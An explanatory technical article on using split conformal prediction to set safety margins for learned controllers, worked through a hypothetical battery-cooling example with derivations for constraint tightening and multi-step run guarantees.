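# Conformal prediction as a safety margin for learned controllers: how it is built and what it guarantees

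## Why does a learned controller need a safety margin?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding the error of a prediction. It takes a predictor's past errors, finds a value that most of them stayed below, and uses it as a bound on the next error that holds with a stated probability. Computer scientists and statisticians developed the method for classification and forecasting, and control engineers now use it for machines that act on learned predictions, such as robots and building energy systems. In these machines, the bound serves as a safety margin, the distance the controller must keep from a limit in its predictions so that the machine itself stays within the limit.

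A learned controller uses a decision rule or planning model fitted to data. Fitted models make mistakes, some more serious than others. In their survey of the field, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the fragility of learned components to hard training problems, a lack of robustness, and differences between the training data and the conditions of use.

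### A battery pack with a 45 °C limit

Suppose an electric car's battery pack must stay at or below 45 °C. A pump drives coolant past the cells. Every five minutes, a controller reads the pack temperature, the electrical load and the outside temperature, then sets the coolant flow for the next five minutes. Pumping and chilling use energy, so the controller should cool no more than necessary. It chooses the flow using a neural network trained on logged drives. For each flow the controller might set, the network predicts ŷ, the highest temperature the pack will reach during the interval. The highest temperature the pack actually reaches is y.

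The car is hypothetical, but its parts closely resemble ones in published work. *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols* (Chowdhury, Al-Wahaibi and Lu, 2024) and *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (Wang, 2026) both impose a 45 °C limit on simulated lithium-ion cells. *Physics-informed Machine Learning for Battery Pack Thermal Management* (2024) uses a neural network to predict the temperature distribution in a battery pack. The simplified physical model in *Energy-Optimal Thermal Management of Heat-Pump Battery Electric Vehicles* (2026) differs from a detailed reference simulation by less than 1.8 °C on average, for temperatures that include the battery's, so a degree or two is a reasonable figure for the error.

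A controller's policy is the rule it uses to turn the observed state into an action. In this example, the policy turns sensor readings into a coolant flow. The nominal model is the approximate model that predicts what an action will do, here the neural network. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) reserves "nominal" for what engineers know beforehand and treats the learned part as a correction to it. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses the term for any approximate model that a planner relies on, including learned networks. The wider sense is used here.

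A standard way to plan with a nominal model is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller computes a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, such as the next twelve coolant settings. It chooses the sequence that minimizes its objective function while keeping the predicted temperatures within the limit. It applies only the first setting, then reads the sensors five minutes later and plans again.

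### Planning exactly to the limit

The pack's true temperature must satisfy y ≤ 45. The controller has to act before y can be measured, so it applies the same limit to its prediction, ŷ ≤ 45. Because cooling uses energy, the acceptable plan that uses the least energy on a hot day will often have ŷ equal to exactly 45. Constrained optimisation routinely produces solutions at the limit. In the fast-charging problem of *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data* (2020), a higher current charges the cell faster but also raises its voltage, so the best solution keeps the voltage at its permitted maximum.

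When the controller plans right up to the temperature limit, the plan has no slack. If the network predicts 45 °C and the pack runs half a degree hotter, the pack breaks the limit. If it runs half a degree cooler, the car only wastes a little energy. If the network errs high and low equally often, the pack overheats in about half of the intervals for which the controller plans to the limit. A more accurate network makes the overshoots smaller, but not rarer, as long as its errors remain evenly split.

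Even a controller that hardly depends on prediction can overshoot a safety limit. Wang simulated a charging controller, not a learned one, that reads the cell's temperature every 15 seconds and cuts the current as the temperature approaches the limit. It was tested under nine combinations of outside temperature and cooling-system health. With the controller's internal limit set to the safety limit of 45.0 °C, the cell reached 45.15 °C and the controller passed only six of the nine conditions. The delay between readings was enough to cause the overshoot. With the internal limit lowered to 44.85 °C, the controller passed all nine.

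Learned predictions make the gap much larger. Natraj and colleagues simulated a small quadrotor that had to fly around obstacles to a goal. The planner relied on a neural network trained on noise-free flight data, but the simulated aircraft flew with random disturbances. About 55% of flights reached the goal without a collision when the planner used no margin, and all of them did when it used a conformal margin set for 90% probability. Those rates cover only the problems for which the planner could find a route with the margin. It solved fewer problems as the margin grew, though still most of them, so a margin can rule out some tasks that the machine could perhaps have completed.

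How much protection should the margin buy? Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. A hard constraint must hold always. A soft constraint merely attaches a penalty to violations. Between them lies the chance constraint, which must hold with at least a chosen probability. For the battery it reads

P(y ≤ 45) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the failure rate that the designer will tolerate. With α = 0.1 the pack must respect the limit with probability at least 90%. A real battery would call for a much smaller α, but 0.1 keeps the arithmetic readable.

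The controller meets such a requirement by planning with a tighter constraint, ŷ ≤ 45 − m, where m is the margin in degrees. If the pack runs no more than m degrees hotter than predicted, it stays at or below 45 °C. So the designer needs to choose m so that the error y − ŷ stays below it with probability 1 − α. Engineers had several ways to do this before conformal prediction.

### Older ways to choose the margin

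The most cautious way to set the margin is to use a bound that the error can never exceed, as robust MPC does. Brunke and colleagues describe its common "tube" form, in which a stabilising controller keeps the true state within a bounded region around the nominal state for every disturbance the designer allows, and the planner tightens its constraints by the size of that region. If the assumed bound is correct, the machine always satisfies its constraints, which is a stronger guarantee than any probabilistic method can offer.

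A worst-case margin requires a bound on the error, but the largest possible error of a neural network predicting temperatures is hard to determine, and some kinds of disturbance have no largest value. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, and add that a worst-case margin may be needlessly conservative when large disturbances are rare. In Wang's simulations, the only fixed charging rate that was safe in all nine conditions took 101 minutes on average to bring the cell from 15% to 80% charge. The controller that adjusted its current to the measured temperature took 63 minutes and was also safe in all nine. Much of that difference is due to feedback, so it overstates the time a better margin alone would save, but it does show how much designing everything for the worst case can slow charging.

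A second approach assumes that the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and sets the margin at a multiple κ of its standard deviation σ. If the network's errors are Gaussian with mean zero and σ = 2 °C, κ = 1.28 gives 90% protection. The margin is about 2.6 °C, so the controller plans to 42.4 °C.

Chowdhury and colleagues built a controller of this type for battery charging. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) proposes a charging current. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a mean and a standard deviation with each prediction, forecasts the next temperature. If the mean plus κ standard deviations exceeds 45 °C, a safety layer substitutes the nearest current that satisfies the constraint. In simulations at a constant outside temperature, the policy alone charged the cell from 10% to 80% in 16.8 minutes but broke the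 limits in almost every training episode. With the safety layer, charging took 18.8 minutes and stayed within the limits once the layer was active.

The margin is only as good as the two assumptions behind it, that the errors are Gaussian and that σ is right. In a second experiment Chowdhury and colleagues trained the Gaussian process at an outside temperature of 10 °C, then raised the temperature gradually to 36 °C and let the battery age. The forecasts went wrong and the cell exceeded 45 °C. Outside temperature was not among the model's inputs, so σ had no way of growing as the weather changed. (A margin computed from old errors would have run into trouble too, since the change is a case of distribution shift, a difference between calibration data and deployment. The result is a warning about σ and doesn't favour any particular alternative.)

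The Gaussian assumption can fail even in stable conditions. In *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017) combined a nominal model with a Gaussian process to race remote-controlled cars. The controller plans several steps ahead by feeding each uncertain prediction into the next, and the resulting distribution is generally not Gaussian. They treated it as Gaussian to keep the computation fast, and acknowledged that this gives up strict guarantees.

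Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin using only the mean and standard deviation, without assuming a bell curve. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, so it is safe, but it makes the margin much larger. The one-sided version needs κ = 3 for 90% protection, which raises the battery's margin from 2.6 °C to 6 °C. Vogel and colleagues compared a Chebyshev margin with a conformal one on a simulated pendulum and found the Chebyshev region clearly larger, partly because the Chebyshev version also had to add up the risk over many time steps.

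Scenario optimisation, the third approach, works from samples. The designer collects, say, 200 recorded histories of load and weather, and has the planner find a coolant schedule that keeps the pack below 45 °C in all of them, or all but a few. The designer doesn't have to specify the shape of the distribution, but the samples must represent the conditions of use. According to Vogel and colleagues, the formal guarantees require the optimisation problem to be convex, which roughly means that a solution no small change can improve is the best one overall, and they often demand a lot of computation. Convexity is an obstacle for the battery because a neural network's predicted temperature is not guaranteed to be a convex function of the coolant flow.

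### The conformal margin

Conformal prediction also uses samples, but it applies them to the predictor's errors and doesn't change the planning problem. The engineer first sets aside a calibration set of logged intervals that were not used to train the network. For each interval, the engineer runs the network, compares its prediction with the pack's actual temperature, and records a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. Lindemann and colleagues give the size of the error as a typical score. For the battery, the signed error y − ŷ is more relevant, since only a pack that is hotter than predicted is dangerous.

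The engineer then sorts the scores and picks one high enough that about 90% of them lie at or below it, with a small upward correction for the limited number of records. This score, called the conformal quantile, q, becomes the margin, and the controller plans to 45 − q.

If the next interval is the same sort of interval as those in the calibration set, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will probably not be among the few largest. This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration scores and the new score does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption, and intervals picked at random from many cars and many days come close. Twelve consecutive intervals from one climb up a mountain road violate it, because the error in one interval is strongly related to the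 error in the next.

This method requires less than the older ones. The errors need not have a known bound or follow a particular distribution, and the network need not be accurate or estimate its own uncertainty well. A poor network produces large scores and therefore a large margin, which makes the controller wasteful but leaves the bound valid. The computation amounts to sorting a list. However, the method does require true outcomes to compare with predictions, and these must come from the conditions in which the controller will work. That is often easy to arrange in a laboratory. For a fleet of cars in changing weather, it is a strong requirement, probably stronger than the word "exchangeability" first suggests.

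The margin can enter a controller by routes other than MPC. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, cover MPC together with control barrier functions, which dispense with a long planning horizon. A control barrier function is a function of the state that is nonnegative wherever the state is safe. For the battery, h = 45 − temperature will do. The controller must then choose actions for which h never falls faster than some rate proportional to h itself:

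dh/dt ≥ −γh.

With γ = 0.1 per minute, a pack at 40 °C may warm by at most 0.5 °C per minute, a pack at 44 °C by at most 0.1 °C per minute, and a pack at 45 °C not at all. Errors undermine this scheme just as they undermine planning. *Improving Fast Charging Safety With Core Temperature Estimation Via Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2026), which applies barrier conditions to a charging battery, handles disturbances with a worst-case version of the constraint. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the safety function with its lowest value over all states that a conformal error bound allows. If the temperature estimate may be wrong by up to q, that lowest value is 45 − q minus the estimate, which is the same subtraction as before.

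Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version of conformal prediction in 1998. In 2002 Vovk, Gammerman and two colleagues introduced the split form, which sets the calibration data aside once so that engineers don't have to retrain the predictor for every new case. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and a 2008 tutorial by Shafer and Vovk made it more accessible. The method spread into control from about 2022. Chee, Hsieh and Pappas used a weighted variant inside learning-based model predictive control (MPC) in 2023, and the survey by Lindemann and colleagues followed in 2024. Since then, Vogel and colleagues have extended the method to MPC for linear systems with unknown disturbances. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees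 for Building Demand Response* (2026) extends it to learned energy management in buildings, computing a separate margin for each prediction step and training the policy with those margins in place.

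## How does a quantile of past errors become a tighter constraint?

Most conformal controllers compute their margin using split conformal prediction. For a single prediction, such as the battery pack's peak temperature over the next five minutes, the calculation has five steps.

1. Divide the logged intervals at random into a training set and a calibration set of n intervals. Fit the network on the training set alone.
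2. Choose the nonconformity score without looking at the calibration set. For the battery it is the signed error y − ŷ.
3. Run the fitted network on every calibration interval and compute the n scores.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". The conformal quantile q is the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
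5. In operation, accept a coolant flow only if ŷ + q is at or below the limit.

The two sets have to stay separate because a network usually fits the intervals it trained on better than new ones, so a margin based on training errors would be too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also covers "full" conformal prediction, which holds no data back. It adds the new case to the training data and refits the model once for every value that y might take, so all the data are used for both training and calibration. The split form is somewhat less statistically efficient but avoids the refitting, and Lindemann and colleagues use only this form in their survey of control applications.

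### Why the next error probably stays below q

The proof assumes that the n calibration scores and the new interval's score are all different. If all n + 1 scores are sorted together, the new score is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to n + 1, by exchangeability. The probability that it is among the k smallest is therefore k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, that probability is at least 1 − α.

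This leaves a small gap, because the engineer computes q from n scores and not from n + 1. The new score doesn't exist yet. But the new score is among the k smallest of the n + 1 exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, and that happens exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, which is q. The two events are the same, so

P(y − ŷ ≤ q) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1).

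Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With a thousand calibration scores it can exceed the target by at most a tenth of a percentage point. (The probability averages over possible calibration sets as well as over new intervals, which is weaker than it may sound.)

The equality holds only if scores never tie, as when they have a continuous distribution. If ties are possible, for example because the sensor and the predictor both work in whole degrees, the lower bound still holds, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the upper bound loosens by the probability that the new score equals one of the old ones. Ties can therefore make the controller more cautious than the designer asked, but not less cautious.

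The proof does not assume that the network is accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random noise, though the predictions would be useless. The upper bound means that, for the chosen score, the margin is roughly no larger than the network's errors require.

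The "+1" in the rank matters when the calibration set is small. With ten calibration scores and α = 0.1, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of the calibration scores, but the next score will stay below it with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The correct rank is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which gives 10/11, or about 91%. To cover 90% of new scores, the margin must cover more than 90% of the calibration scores, or at least a fraction (1−α)(1+1/n).

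Lindemann and colleagues checked the result on a simulated robot whose noisy sensors report the positions of two targets. They set α = 0.05 and repeated the experiment 500 times for each size of calibration set, drawing a fresh set and one fresh test case each time. The test error stayed within the bound in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. The theory predicts almost exactly 95% in all three cases. Over 500 repetitions, the percentage typically varies by about one point by chance, so these results agree with the theory.

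### The battery with 99 calibration intervals

Suppose the engineer has kept 99 logged intervals for calibration, so n + 1 is 100. At α = 0.1, the rank is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 °C, the controller plans to a limit of 45 − 1.8 = 43.2 °C, and the pack stays at or below 45 °C in the next interval with probability at least 90%. This error and the others in the table are hypothetical.

| Tolerated failure rate α | Rank k | Margin q | Planned limit |
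|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 1.8 °C | 43.2 °C |
| 0.05 | 95 | 2.3 °C | 42.7 °C |
| 0.01 | 99 (the largest error) | 4.1 °C | 40.9 °C |
| 0.005 | 100 (no such error) | infinite | none |

At α = 0.01 the margin equals the worst error in the calibration set. One odd interval, perhaps a sensor fault or an unusually steep hill, then determines how hard the car cools on every later drive. At α = 0.005 the rank is ⌈99.5⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 scores, so the margin is infinite and no coolant flow satisfies the constraint. This result is correct but unhelpful. Ninety-nine intervals can't support a claim about a one-in-200 event without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and the reason for using the method was to avoid such assumptions.

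The minimum amount of data follows from requiring k ≤ n. This means (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ (1−α)/α.

The designer needs at least 9 scores for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01, 199 for α = 0.005, and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million per interval. At five minutes per interval, a single car would have to drive without stopping for about nine and a half years to collect that last number. A fleet could do it far sooner, but only if its intervals are exchangeable with those of the car that will use the margin. A designer will want considerably more scores than the minimum, so that q doesn't depend on the single largest error. With 999 intervals and α = 0.005, for example, q is the fifth largest.

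### Why the score keeps its sign

Many introductions to the method use the absolute error |y − ŷ|, which makes the margin larger than a temperature ceiling requires. If the network's errors are spread evenly around zero, about half of the largest absolute errors come from intervals in which the pack ran cooler than predicted. Those intervals were safe, but they still count toward the permitted failures. The 90th smallest absolute error is then roughly the 95th smallest signed error, 2.3 °C in the table instead of 1.8 °C. The controller cools an extra half degree and gets about 95% protection when the target was 90%.

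*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a signed score for the same reason. A model predicts the value of a proposed design, and the procedure advances the design only if it can certify that the true value is above a threshold. Only overestimates can cause a wrong approval, so the score is the prediction minus the true value, divided by a measure of scale.

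In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), the score also doesn't depend on the size of harmless errors. A learned function estimates how safe each state is, and a safety filter uses that estimate to determine when a backup controller takes over. The score is the amount by which the function overestimates safety, or zero if it underestimates. For the battery, the equivalent would be max(0, y − ŷ).

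The two scores give the same margin as long as q is positive, but different margins when the network is biased towards caution. If it usually predicts temperatures about 3 °C too high, the 90th smallest signed error might be −1.2 °C, and the controller would plan for temperatures up to 46.2 °C. The proof still holds, because the pack will still probably end up below 45 °C. With the truncated score, q is zero and the planned limit stays at 45 °C. Many engineers would probably prefer that, since a planned limit above the real one is safe only while the network's bias lasts.

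An absolute error makes sense when there are limits on both sides. If the pack must stay between 15 °C and 45 °C, one quantile of |y − ŷ| moves both limits inward. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives the one-sided region from the rank argument above and remarks that a two-sided interval might be preferable in practice. That is reasonable advice for general prediction, but in control the choice should depend on whether the constraint has a limit on one side or both.

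### Four ways to tighten a constraint

So far q bounds an error, but the designer wants to bound the machine's behaviour. In each of the forms below, the engineer assumes that the error is at most q and shows by algebra that the machine then stays within its limit. The error is at most q with probability at least 1 − α, so the machine stays within its limit with at least that probability.

**A limit on the predicted quantity itself.** This is the battery's case. The controller imposes ŷ + q ≤ 45. If y − ŷ ≤ q, then

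y = ŷ + (y − ŷ) ≤ ŷ + q ≤ 45.

The building controller in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* applies the same subtraction to several state variables together. Its score is the largest error across them, so a single number is both the radius of the error region and the distance by which every upper and lower bound moves inward. The limits on the control inputs don't change, because the margin covers errors in predicting the state, and the controller doesn't have to predict its own commands.

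**A limit on a function of the predicted quantity.** Often the predictor forecasts one thing and the limit concerns another. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, plan a robot's path among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be, and the safety condition concerns the distance between pedestrian and robot. Write x for the robot's position, y for the pedestrian's, and

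c(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ − 0.5,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. The robot is safe when c is at least zero, meaning that it keeps half a metre away if the units are metres.

The argument needs to know how much an error in y can change c. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never changes its output by more than L times that distance. Moving a pedestrian by 30 cm changes the gap to the robot by at most 30 cm, so here L = 1. The score is the distance ‖y − ŷ‖ between actual and predicted position, and the planner imposes

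c(x, ŷ) ≥ Lq.

If the pedestrian turns out to be within q of the predicted position, then

c(x, y) ≥ c(x, ŷ) − L‖y − ŷ‖ ≥ Lq − Lq = 0.

With q = 0.3 m, the robot must plan to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian's predicted position. The constant L converts an error in the prediction into an error in the constraint c. If the engineer measured c in centimetres but positions in metres, L would be 100 and the margin would be 30 cm, which is still 0.3 m.

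The same constraint, with the inequality reversed, applies to the simulated robot with noisy sensors, which must pass within 0.6 of each target's true position but knows only the sensed position. The survey's planner therefore requires the robot to pass within 0.6 − q of the sensed position. If the sensor error is at most q, the triangle inequality puts the robot within (0.6 − q) + q = 0.6 of the true target. The score for each calibration case is the larger of the two sensor errors, so one quantile covers both targets.

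**A linear limit on several quantities.** Suppose the limit has the form aᵀx ≤ b, where x is now a list of state variables and a is a list of weights. Geometrically, the safe states form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The predicted state is x̂, and the error in each component i is at most eᵢ in either direction, so the errors lie in a box. The tightened constraint is

aᵀx̂ ≤ b − |a|ᵀe,

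where |a| replaces each weight by its absolute value.

An example shows why the absolute values are needed. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of two modules in the battery pack, where the first may be at most 5 °C hotter than the second. Then a = (1, −1) and b = 5. If each predicted temperature is within 1.5 °C of the truth, e = (1.5, 1.5). Without the absolute values, aᵀe = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the constraint would have no margin and the controller could plan for 40 °C and 35 °C. If the first module then ran 1.5 °C hotter than predicted and the second 1.5 °C cooler, the actual temperatures would be 41.5 °C and 33.5 °C, a difference of 8 °C, even though both errors are inside the box. With the absolute values, the margin is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 °C, so the controller plans for a difference of at most 2 °C.

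The general proof uses the worst error in the box. The true state is x̂ + δ, where δ is the error, so aᵀx = aᵀx̂ + aᵀδ. Each term aᵢδᵢ is at most |aᵢ|eᵢ, which it reaches when δᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ and its largest permitted size, eᵢ. The sum aᵀδ is therefore at most |a|ᵀe, so aᵀx ≤ b whenever aᵀx̂ ≤ b − |a|ᵀe. Hewing and colleagues prove this for any number of linear limits at once. They derived their boxes from Gaussian standard deviations, but the same geometry applies to a box from any source.

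If the engineer builds a conformal box from a separate 90% quantile for each of the two modules, the bounds may fail in different intervals, so the box could fail up to 20% of the time. Engineers usually avoid this by scoring each calibration interval by its largest component error, max |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|. The quantile of that score gives a box with equal sides that contains all the component errors at once with probability 1 − α. If the components have different units or typical error sizes, the engineer can first divide each error by a fixed scale.

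For a set of possible errors of any shape, the margin is the largest value that aᵀδ takes on the set, which is called the support function. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) uses support functions to rewrite power grid constraints for boxes, regions defined by various norms, and intersections of the two. Vogel and colleagues use ellipsoids shaped by the observed covariance of the errors. An ellipsoid centred on zero with covariance matrix Σ is the set of δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ q², and its margin is q√(aᵀΣa).

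The shape can change the margin a good deal. On a hot day both battery modules will probably run hotter than predicted, and their errors will then largely cancel in the difference. A box still allows for errors in opposite directions, so an ellipsoid stretched along the direction of common errors gives a smaller margin. If the temperature difference is the only limit that matters, the engineer can score the error in the difference directly and use the same simple subtraction as for a single temperature. Hewing and colleagues similarly remark that treating several linear limits jointly can be conservative, and that it may be better in practice to bound the probability of violating each one.

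**A limit on the rate of change.** A control barrier function h restricts how fast the state may approach the limit, so the error that matters is the one in the predicted rate of change of the state. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, write the true rate as f(x, u) for state x and action u, and the learned model's rate as f̂(x, u). Their score is the largest value of ‖f − f̂‖ along a whole calibration run. One quantile therefore bounds the model's error at every moment of a new run. The controller then imposes

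∇h · f̂(x, u) ≥ −γh(x) + ‖∇h‖q,

where ∇h is the gradient, the list of slopes of h in each state variable. Without the last term this is the ordinary barrier condition with the model in place of the truth.

To see that the extra term is enough, split the true rate of change of h into the model's part and the error's part:

dh/dt = ∇h · f̂ + ∇h · (f − f̂).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last product is at least −‖∇h‖‖f − f̂‖. If the model error is at most q, the product is therefore at least −‖∇h‖q, which the added term cancels, leaving dh/dt ≥ −γh. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a run that starts with h ≥ 0 never leaves the safe set. The norm ‖∇h‖ has the same role here as L in the pedestrian example, but it depends on the current state, so the controller adds less margin where h is nearly flat.

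For the battery's barrier function, 45 − temperature, ‖∇h‖ = 1. If γ stays at 0.1 per minute and the model's predicted warming rate is wrong by at most q = 0.2 °C per minute, the predicted rate must be at most 0.1 × (45 − temperature) − 0.2. A pack at 40 °C may warm by a predicted 0.3 °C per minute, instead of the 0.5 allowed without a margin. At 43 °C the predicted rate must be zero or less, and at 44 °C the model must predict cooling of at least 0.1 °C per minute. The error bound on the rate therefore acts much like a temperature margin of q/γ = 2 °C. A smaller γ makes that margin larger, because a controller that limits warming earlier has to allow for model error over a longer approach to 45 °C. The derivation assumes that the error bound holds, but this assumption can fail in closed loop because the controller's own actions affect which states the pack visits.

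### Errors above q that do no harm

If the error is at most q, the limit holds, but the limit can also hold when the error is larger than q. On a cool morning, the controller might predict a peak of 38 °C with the pump barely running. If the pack then reaches 43 °C, the error of 5 °C is far above the margin of 1.8 °C, but the pack is still within its limit. An error of at most 1.8 °C is equivalent to staying within the limit only when the controller plans for a peak of exactly 43.2 °C.

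With the other forms, an error can exceed the quantile without doing harm in even more cases, because their margins allow for errors in the worst direction. A pedestrian who ends up a metre from the predicted spot may have moved away from the robot. If two battery modules both run 3 °C hotter than predicted, their temperatures are well outside the box, but the difference between them is exactly as planned. For a barrier controller, an error is harmless when the model overestimates how fast the pack will warm.

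Coverage is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose the controller plans right up to the tightened limit in a fifth of all intervals and stays far below it otherwise. If errors are no worse in those intervals than elsewhere, the pack will overheat about 2% of the time, not 10%. That low rate doesn't show that the margin is too large for its stated purpose. A clean record doesn't show that the margin is valid either, because a car with a badly outdated margin that covers perhaps 70% of errors might still get through a whole winter without overheating. To check coverage, an engineer has to compare errors with q directly rather than count violations.

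The gap also suggests that a smaller margin could be enough if the score counted only errors that lead to unsafe actions. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) constructs such a score. To apply it to the battery, leaving out the scaling factor, suppose the controller could have chosen a low, medium or high flow in one calibration interval. The pack would have peaked at 48, 44 and 40 °C respectively, and the network predicted 47, 41 and 39 °C.

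The baseline score is the largest error over all possible decisions, which here is the 3 °C error at medium flow. That error is harmless because medium flow was in fact safe. Only the low flow was unsafe, and the network had already predicted a temperature 2 °C above the limit for it. The new score is the smallest margin that would have ruled out every unsafe choice. In this interval it is −2 °C, because the prediction for low flow could have been 2 °C lower and still have excluded it.

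The new score never exceeds the baseline. An unsafe flow has a true temperature above 45 °C, so 45 minus the prediction is always less than the true temperature minus the prediction. The quantile, and therefore the margin, is never larger either. Both scores consider every possible decision, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which permitted decision the controller picks. The simple score y − ŷ lacks this advantage because it is computed only for the flow that the car actually used.

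The method requires knowing what would have happened under decisions that nobody took. This is easy in the paper's test problem, where a decision consists of two quantities that must meet uncertain requirements. Once the requirements are known, anyone can work out which decisions would have failed. A battery log, however, records only the temperature under the flow that the pump delivered. The engineer would have to simulate the temperatures under other flows, and the simulator's errors would then enter the scores.

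## How can one margin cover a whole run?

So far the margin protects the battery for a single five-minute interval. A 100-minute drive has 20 intervals, and the pack must stay within its limit in all of them. If the error stays below q with probability 90% in each interval, and the intervals are independent, it stays below q in all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Real intervals are not independent, and dependence can substantially raise or lower that figure. If one drive in ten, up a mountain in August, produces errors above q in every interval and the other nine produce none, then 90% of drives have no large errors. But every drive could also have at least one, because 20 intervals at 10% each average two large errors per drive. Coverage of 90% per step is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90% coverage over the whole run.

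The designer therefore needs to state the requirement for the run as a whole:

P(y₁ ≤ 45, y₂ ≤ 45, …, y_T ≤ 45) ≥ 1 − α.

To calibrate for this, the engineer treats each run as one record, because whole drives may be exchangeable even though consecutive intervals within a drive are not. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the calibration runs are drawn independently, the errors within a run can depend on each other in any way. Since n now counts runs, a calibration set of 100 records requires 100 drives, even though a car can log 100 intervals in five.

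### Dividing the failure rate among the steps

The simplest repair uses the union bound, or Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. The engineer computes a separate conformal quantile for each step, at a miscoverage level of α/T instead of α. Then

P(at least one error exceeds its margin) ≤ T × α/T = α.

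For T = 20 and α = 0.05, each step may fail with probability 0.0025. The minimum-sample formula then requires at least 399 calibration runs. With exactly 399, each step's margin is the largest error at that step in the calibration set.

The bound is more conservative when errors cluster in the same runs. If errors at the 20 steps are independent and each exceeds its margin exactly 0.25% of the time, 4.9% of runs (1 − 0.9975²⁰) contain a failure, which is close to the 5% the designer allowed. If the same 0.25% of runs fail at every step, only 0.25% of runs contain a failure, a twentieth of what the designer allowed. Prediction errors often cluster. A predictor that misjudges where a pedestrian is heading will probably be wrong about every later position too.

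The steps don't need equal shares of α. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, prove the bound for a path with a different confidence level at each step. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step, so a path that passes close to an obstacle only once could use most of α there.

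### Scoring the run by its largest error

The other standard repair changes the score. For each calibration run, the engineer computes the error at every step and keeps only the largest:

R = max(y₁ − ŷ₁, …, y_T − ŷ_T).

This gives one score per run, and q is the usual quantile of those scores at level α. The largest error is at most q exactly when every error is at most q. One application of the rank argument therefore gives

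P(y_t − ŷ_t ≤ q for every t) ≥ 1 − α,

without dividing α. For α = 0.05 the minimum is 19 runs, whether the run has 20 steps or 2,000. In driving time, that is about 32 hours for the battery, compared with 665 hours for the union bound.

The difference remains when data are plentiful. With 399 runs, the maximum score puts q at rank 380, so the 19 worst runs lie above the margin, whereas the union bound has to cover the largest error at each step. As Calafiore (2026) explains in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, a run that is extreme at many steps uses up one discard, rather than part of the risk allowance at each of those steps.

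### Giving each step its own margin

When some steps are harder to predict than others, a plain maximum makes the margin larger than it needs to be at the easier steps. Suppose the network forecasts the whole drive at the start. Its error might rarely exceed 2 °C in the first interval but often approach 6 °C in the twentieth. The largest error will then usually come from the end of the drive, and q will be about 6 °C. The controller would have to plan to a limit of 39 °C even in the first interval, where 43 °C would have been nearly enough.

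Cleaveland and colleagues solve this by weighting the errors before taking the maximum:

R = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T),

where e_t is the error at step t. If the quantile of R is q, the margin at step t is q/w_t. A small weight at a late step allows a large error there without enlarging the early margins. In the battery example, the engineer could use weights of 1/2 for the first interval and 1/6 for the last, with values in between for the rest. If q came out at 1.1, the margins would run from 2.2 °C to 6.6 °C. The last margin is a little larger than before, because errors early in the drive can now also push a run above the quantile.

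To choose the weights, they split the calibration runs in two. They use the first part to search for weights that add up to one and minimize the quantile of R. If the weights didn't have to add up to one, setting them all to zero would make the score zero and the margins meaningless. They then compute q from the second part alone, for the same reason that engineers keep calibration data out of training.

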